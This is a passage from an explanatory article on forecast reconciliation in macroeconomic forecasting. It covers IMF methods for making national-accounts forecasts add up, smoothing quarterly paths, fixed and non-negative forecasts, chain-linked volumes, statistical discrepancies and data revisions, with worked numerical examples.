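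The Australian and euro-area experiments used only ARIMA models, each based on the past values of a single series. Bisaglia and colleagues report that Athanasopoulos and colleagues found these models forecast Australian GDP well, even compared with more complex ones. But a forecasting institution also has business surveys, monthly indicators and knowledge of the government's plans. In the five-series example, reconciliation cuts the error variance of the GDP forecast by 45 percent, from 4 to 2.18. If better information had already reduced the variance from 4 to 1, with nothing else changed, reconciliation would cut it by only 17 percent.

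Single-series models also make it hard to say why reconciliation helps. Nguyen and colleagues point out that reconciled forecasts satisfy a true constraint and pool information from many separate models. A GDP forecast might improve mainly because it uses the history of imports, which a model with both series could have used from the start. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to repeat the GDP experiments with base models that already use information from other series.

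Both samples end before the pandemic, which could have distorted the weights for years. Suppose two series have uncorrelated forecast errors with a variance of 1 in 79 quarters, and both forecasts are too high by 10 in one quarter of 2020. Over all 80 quarters, that one quarter raises the estimated variance of each error to 2.24 and the estimated correlation from 0 to 0.56. A forecaster who keeps it in the sample will treat the two errors as closely related in normal times too, but one who removes it must decide which other unusual quarters to exclude.

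## 2022 to 2026: forecasting institutions, and identities that hold only approximately

Official forecasters usually start with a few figures that are already settled, such as the government's spending plans, and build the rest of the accounts around them, whereas the GDP experiments started with a separate model for every series. Official forecasters also face cases that the simple formula does not fit, because some quantities cannot be negative, some published totals differ from the sum of their parts, and statisticians will revise most of the data later.

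### How IMF forecasters make the accounts add up

The IMF publishes forecasts up to five years ahead in its *World Economic Outlook*. A team for each country prepares them from official statistics, discussions with the authorities and private experts, and its own analysis. *Systematizing Macroframework Forecasting* (Ando and Kim, 2022) describes how such forecasts are usually made. Forecasters have good information on a few variables, often GDP and the government's budget. They project the others from these, using rules of thumb, such as a stable ratio of consumption to GDP, or regressions on a few hand-picked variables. The results rarely add up, so forecasters let one variable absorb the difference. If that residual looks unreasonable, they change some of the other figures and try again.

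An example shows why they may need several rounds. Suppose a forecaster expects GDP of 100, government spending of 25 and exports of 30, and sets consumption at 55 percent of GDP and private investment at 18 percent. Imports are the residual, so they must be 28. The forecaster then lowers GDP to 99. Consumption falls to 54.45 and private investment to 17.82, but imports rise to 28.27, although a weaker economy would normally import less. The forecaster then has to lower consumption or investment further, and repeat the work whenever the GDP forecast changes.

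A separate IMF team then checks that the accounts are consistent. A forecast can pass this check and still have an implausible residual, so the country team's judgement matters as much as the arithmetic.

### Filling in the accounts around known figures

Ando and Kim replaced the rounds of adjustment with two steps. The first predicts each unknown variable from the known ones, whose future values the forecaster supplies. The second reconciles the predictions while holding the known values fixed, using the 1942 formula with a variance of zero for every known figure.

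Ando and Kim tested the method on France, with annual data from 1980. Most of the 35 known variables were fiscal, and the others included GDP and the current account balance. The 18 unknown variables included consumption, investment, imports and exports, and 11 identities connected them. With two years of lags, each regression had 141 possible predictors and only about 40 observations. They therefore used the elastic net, a regression method that shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They expressed most variables as shares of GDP, so the spending shares had to sum to one.

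For 2016 to 2021, the typical errors one year ahead, averaged over the 18 variables, were:

| Forecast | Error, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| *World Economic Outlook* | 1.54 |
| Regressions alone | 1.45 |
| Regressions, then reconciliation | 1.23 |
| The same, using actual values of the known variables | 1.21 |

The two steps together reduced the error by 20 percent, and about 70 percent of that reduction came from reconciliation. Better forecasts of GDP and the budget would have added little, as the last row shows.

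The average reflects fewer separate improvements than it appears to. The forecaster supplies public investment, public saving and the current account, so the identities give total investment, private investment, national saving and private saving nearly the same error. A better investment forecast therefore counts about four times in the average. The errors also cover only six years, including the first year of the pandemic. Ando and Kim estimated the 171 distinct variances and covariances of the 18 variables' errors from five past errors per series.

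A second test, on the Seychelles, used exports of services, which include tourism, in place of the fiscal variables. The error fell by about 15 percent. The method improved forecasts of trade, but its forecasts of consumption and investment were worse than the published ones. In France, it had improved forecasts of consumption and investment more than forecasts of trade. The choice of known variables thus affects which forecasts improve, and a country economist may make that choice better than a formula would.

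Ando and Kim warn that the regressions depend on past correlations, which a new policy may change. Errors in the known figures also spread to the others, so they advise treating a doubtful figure as unknown.

### Keeping the path smooth

IMF forecasters also need quarterly figures that agree with the annual forecast. Ando (2024), in *Smooth Forecast Reconciliation*, describes a common practice in which economists forecast the first three quarters and let the fourth absorb the difference. In the earlier example of a series that stands at 100 in a year that must total 410, this gives a fourth quarter of 110. The table compares that path with two others that also total 410:

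| Path | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Least-squares score | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter as residual | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Minimum variance | 101.33 | 102.33 | 103.00 | 103.33 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| Straight line | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The score uses the random-walk covariance matrix from that example. Roughness is the sum of the squared differences between each quarter-to-quarter change and the one before it. The Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool for smoothing a series, uses the same measure.

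Ando adds roughness to the least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \ (\tilde{y} - \hat{y})'W^{-1}(\tilde{y} - \hat{y}) + \tilde{y}'\Phi\tilde{y} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\tilde{y} = r.$$

The matrix $\Phi$ calculates the roughness of each series and multiplies it by a chosen weight. For quarterly data, Ando starts from the filter's customary weight of 1,600 and divides it by the smallest forecast error variance of the series, so that the result does not depend on the units. The solution has a simple form. Write $V = (W^{-1} + \Phi)^{-1}$ and $s = VW^{-1}\hat{y}$, where $s$ is a smoothed version of the base forecasts. Then

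$$\tilde{y} = s - VC'(CVC')^{-1}(Cs - r),$$

which is Stone's formula applied to the smoothed forecasts, with $V$ in place of $W$. Unlike ordinary reconciliation, it is not a projection, so applying it a second time smooths the forecasts further.

Ando tested the method on American real GDP, using the IMF's forecasts of October 2023. The base forecasts repeated the latest quarterly growth rate. Reconciling them with the IMF's annual forecasts produced an unintended boom and bust in the second half of 2024. The smoothed version closely followed the IMF's published quarterly path.

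In a test covering 1996 to 2020, the smoothed forecasts were slightly more accurate than those reconciled without smoothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both methods used the actual annual figures, so the test measured how well they divided known annual figures into quarters, not how well they predicted GDP.

Minimum-variance reconciliation is optimal only with the right $W$, which in the table above gives a smooth path without any penalty for roughness. Ando had to estimate the covariances of 11 quarterly errors from ten past periods. The smoothing may have compensated for mistakes in those estimates, which would explain why it did no harm.

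Ando then forecast annual and quarterly GDP together. The results differed considerably from the IMF's until Ando required them to match its annual GDP figures for 2023 to 2025 and its long-run growth rate. In a last example, Ando added domestic demand, the foreign balance and the statistical discrepancy, for a total of 59 forecasts and 28 constraints. The smoothed paths again stayed close to the IMF's, except for the discrepancy. This shows that the method can reproduce what economists do by hand, but it isn't evidence that their forecasts are accurate.

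### From working papers to use

Ando, Das and Orazbayev (2025), in *A Python Package to Assist Macroframework Forecasting*, introduced free software for the method. A user leaves the unknown cells of a table blank, fills in any future values already settled, and types the identities as text. The software produces only single-number forecasts, although its developers explain how to simulate a range around them.

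By default, the software estimates $W$ from five past errors and pulls the variances towards their common average. Suppose a fixed total has two components whose estimated error variances are 100 and 1, with no covariance. The default formula changes these to about 79 and 22, so the component with the smaller variance absorbs 21 percent of any gap instead of 1 percent. Equal weights distorted the forecasts for Malta in much the same way. Ando and colleagues also offer a setting that keeps the variances separate, which they recommend for series in different units.

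In a 2025 talk on *Forecast Reconciliation*, Anastasios Panagiotelis, who helped develop the geometric account of reconciliation, listed the IMF among the organisations that use such methods, along with Google, IBM, Huawei and Volkswagen. The IMF's main published forecasts may be produced differently. In 2024, Ando still described them as the work of economists who use their own techniques and judgement, and used them as a benchmark.

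### Forecasts that must not change

Ando and Kim held most of their variables fixed. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, studied which forecasts a user can fix and how fixing them affects accuracy. The fixed series may come from different levels of a hierarchy, but they must not determine one another. In the example with GDP, consumption, other spending, wages and profits, a forecaster can fix GDP, consumption and wages together. Fixing GDP, consumption and other spending leaves no solution unless consumption and other spending already add up to GDP.

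Suppose the finance ministry insists on its GDP forecast of 100. The spending components, forecast at 62 and 40, then become 61.33 and 38.67, and wages and profits rise from 60 and 35 to 61.25 and 38.75. If GDP could be adjusted too, it would fall to 99. Fixing GDP also separates the spending and income sides of the accounts, so the spending forecasts can no longer help to correct the wage forecast. If the ministry's forecast is no better than before, its error variance stays at 4 instead of falling to 2.18, and the variance for consumption falls to 3.11 instead of 2.91.

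Fixing a forecast can nevertheless improve accuracy when the estimated weights are poor. Zhang and colleagues simulated four monthly series, two subtotals and a total. They forecast the total with exponential smoothing and the other series with ARIMA models, which suited the data less well. Using shrinkage weights, they obtained these typical errors:

| | Total | Subtotals | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
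| Base forecasts | 21.40 | 12.66 | 7.70 |
| Ordinary reconciliation | 22.10 | 12.45 | 7.63 |
| Reconciliation with the total fixed | 21.40 | 12.17 | 7.53 |

Fixing the total preserved the best forecast and improved the others. It made almost no difference when every series used exponential smoothing.

They also forecast sales of 1,905 food products during eight promotions at a Chinese online retailer. They fixed the forecasts of total sales, of products that rarely sold, and of products with over a year of data. With diagonal weights and no negative forecasts allowed, the scaled errors were:

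| | Total | Subcategories | Newer products | Rarely sold products | Established products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 2.94 | 2.66 | 2.04 | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| Ordinary reconciliation | 2.77 | 2.40 | 1.83 | 1.52 | 1.19 |
| Some forecasts fixed | 2.94 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 1.08 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that holding some forecasts fixed never made any group's forecasts less accurate than its base forecasts, while ordinary reconciliation made forecasts for rarely sold products much worse. But ordinary reconciliation did better for total sales, subcategories and newer products, the other three groups where the methods differed most in what they could adjust. Holding the total fixed was therefore a mistake here, even though the researchers had considered it reliable.

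### Numbers that cannot be negative

In an earlier example, the forecasts were 900 visitors for a country and 600, 350 and 10 for its three regions. Reconciliation with equal weights changed them to 915 for the country and 585, 335 and −5 for the regions. Replacing −5 with zero breaks the sum again, because the regions then total 920 rather than the country's 915.

The remedy is to add the condition that no regional forecast may be negative and solve the least-squares problem again. The smallest region then gets zero, and closing the remaining gap of 50 moves the other three figures by 16.67 each, to 916.67 for the country and 583.33 and 333.33 for the two larger regions. With many series, nobody knows in advance which ones will end at zero, so the computer has to search for the solution. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Non-negative Forecast Reconciliation*, compared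 three ways of searching. In their test on real data, the condition made the most detailed forecasts negligibly more accurate and the aggregate ones negligibly less so.

The condition also introduces a bias. If errors would otherwise put a region's forecast at −5 or 15 with equal probability, the average is 5, but replacing −5 with zero raises it to 7.5. In national accounts, the forecaster must also choose which series to apply the condition to, because exports cannot be negative but inventory change, net exports and the statistical discrepancy can.

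Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, present software that can hold chosen forecasts fixed, rule out negative ones and handle identities that do not form a tree. In their comparison of eleven packages or pairs of packages, only their own and its Python version do all three. They leave out the IMF's package, which can also combine fixed values with limits on other forecasts.

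### Why chain-linked volumes do not add up

Ando and Kim imposed the spending identity on GDP at current prices but not on real GDP, because chain-linked components do not sum to the total. Statisticians measure real growth by valuing two years' quantities at the same prices. Many update those prices every year, then multiply the annual growth rates together to form a chain.

Take an economy that produces only computers and food. In year 0, it makes 10 computers at a price of 10 and 100 units of food at a price of 1. The number of computers then doubles every year while their price halves, and nothing changes for food:

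| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, quantity × price | 10 × 10 | 20 × 5 | 40 × 2.5 |
| Food, quantity × price | 100 × 1 | 100 × 1 | 100 × 1 |
| Total at the previous year's prices | | 300 | 300 |
| Total at current prices | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Linked volume of computers | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Linked volume of food | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linked volume of the total | 200 | 300 | 450 |

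In each year, the total at the previous year's prices is 300, against 200 at current prices the year before, so real growth is 50 percent. Linking gives 200 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 450 for year 2, but the linked components sum to 500. They differ because the sum of the components values every computer at its year-0 price of 10, while the linked total values the growth in year 2 at the year-1 price of 5. If a forecaster required the components to equal the total, reconciliation would change three correct numbers. The gap of 50 is large because computer prices fall so fast; if all prices changed in the same proportion, there would be no gap.

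A forecaster can avoid the problem by reconciling the forecasts at current prices and then removing the forecast price changes, which requires a price forecast for each component. The forecaster can also reconcile at the previous year's prices, where 200 for computers and 100 for food add up to the total of 300, and then link the results.

Contributions to growth also add up to total growth. Computers made up half of spending in year 1, and their volume doubled in year 2, so they contributed 50 percentage points. Food contributed nothing, and total growth was 50 percent. In a forecast several years ahead, however, the later shares depend on prices and quantities that the forecaster has yet to predict. The identity then involves products of unknown numbers, so a fixed matrix $C$ cannot express it.

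Some forecasters instead treat the difference between the linked total and the sum of its parts as another series. Including it makes the parts add up to the total, but it reflects changes in relative prices and should not be mistaken for poor measurement.

### Discrepancies and error terms

Forecasters also need to forecast any published statistical discrepancy. Suppose a forecaster predicts American GDP of 100 from spending and 98.5 from income, each with an error variance of 1. The two measures are equal in principle, but measured spending exceeded measured income by 0.7 percent of GDP in 2025. If the forecaster expects a gap of 0.7, with a variance of 0.25, the inconsistency left to remove is only 100 − 98.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. The formula then gives 99.64 for spending, 98.86 for income and 0.79 for the discrepancy. Assuming no discrepancy would put both measures at 99.25.

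The exact identity is right for estimating the true size of the economy, but forecasts of the published figures should include the discrepancy, because the official data will contain it too. Forecasts of the discrepancy itself can be poor, since it comes from measurement errors that may disappear when better data arrive. Ando and Kim included it among their unknown variables for France, and their forecast errors for it were more volatile than the IMF's.

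A forecaster can also leave the discrepancy out of the list of series and treat it as an error in the identity, so that $Cy = r + v$, where $v$ averages zero, has variance $U$ and is unrelated to the forecast errors. The earlier formula for uncertain annual totals then gives the same adjusted forecasts as including the discrepancy as a series with a base forecast of zero and a variance of $U$.

Such an error term is well suited to regional growth rates. Suppose one region produces 60 percent of national output and grows by 10 percent, while the other produces 40 percent and does not grow. National output then grows by 6 percent. Economists often measure growth as the change in the logarithm of output, multiplied by 100. On that measure the regions grow by 9.53 and zero, which gives a weighted average of 5.72, but the country grows by 5.83. The difference is tiny at ordinary growth rates.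 Larger differences can arise because statisticians compile regional and national figures from different sources and revise them at different times.

The review *Forecast Reconciliation* cites a 2022 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper by Gary Koop, Stuart McIntyre, James Mitchell and Aubrey Poon, *Using stochastic hierarchical aggregation constraints to nowcast regional economic aggregates*. A nowcast is an estimate for the present or recent past, made before the official figure appears. A stochastic constraint has an error term, so it holds only approximately.

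For example, suppose official data show national growth of 1.0 percent, while a forecaster's nowcasts for two regions of equal size are 2.0 and 1.0 percent, each with an error variance of 1. The exact constraint lowers the nowcasts to 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1.0. With $U = 0.1$, they fall only to 1.58 and 0.58, which average 1.08. The forecaster can estimate $U$ from past years that have both regional and national data. Choosing a large $U$ merely to avoid changing the nowcasts would discard most of the information in the national figure.

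### When the data will change

Even an exact identity applies to figures that statisticians will revise. Ando and Kim chose to count the figures in the following year's data as the outcome. For example, they compared the forecasts for 2016 with the figures published by April 2017, although later revisions were possible.

Every complete release of the accounts adds up, from the first to the last, and so does a coherent forecast. But figures from different releases may not add up. If a forecaster takes consumption from this month's release and GDP from last year's, the components may fail to sum to GDP only because of revisions. The forecaster should therefore take all the outcomes used to estimate $W$ from the same release.

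Revisions need not change the best adjustment. Let $y$ be the first release and $z$ the final one, with $W_y$ and $W_z$ the covariance matrices of the forecast errors against each. With $r = 0$, both releases satisfy the identities, so $Cy = Cz = 0$ and

$$CW_zC' = CW_yC', \qquad W_zC' = W_yC' - \text{Cov}(z - y, C\hat{y}).$$

If the revisions $z - y$ are unrelated to the discrepancies between the base forecasts, the last term is zero. The 1942 formula then gives the same adjusted forecasts for both releases, even though the forecasts will probably miss the final data by more.

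Diagonal weights do not have this property. In the earlier example, the forecasts were 95 for the total, 70 for consumption and 20 for investment, with error variances of 4, 1 and 4. Suppose later revisions to investment have a variance of 5 and change the total by the same amount. Measured against the final data, the error variances are then 9, 1 and 9, and the errors in investment and the total have a covariance of 5. Reconciliation still raises consumption by 0.56 and investment by 2.22 if it includes that covariance, but diagonal weights raise them by 0.26 and 2.37.

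The last term is not zero if the forecaster has information that statisticians will use only later. Tax records, for instance, might show strong profits before the official accounts do. A discrepancy between the forecasts of profits and GDP could then help predict the revision, and the best adjustment would depend on which release the forecaster wanted to predict.

Treating recent data as exact causes a different problem. Ando held the latest published quarter fixed and did not account for revisions. Suppose an institution forecasts 410 for the year, and the first two quarters are published as 102 and 103, which leaves 205 for the other two. Statisticians then raise the first two figures to 103 and 104. If the annual forecast stays at 410, only 203 remains, so evidence of a stronger economy lowers the forecast for the rest of the year. The forecaster should reconsider the annual figure before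 reconciling the quarters with it.
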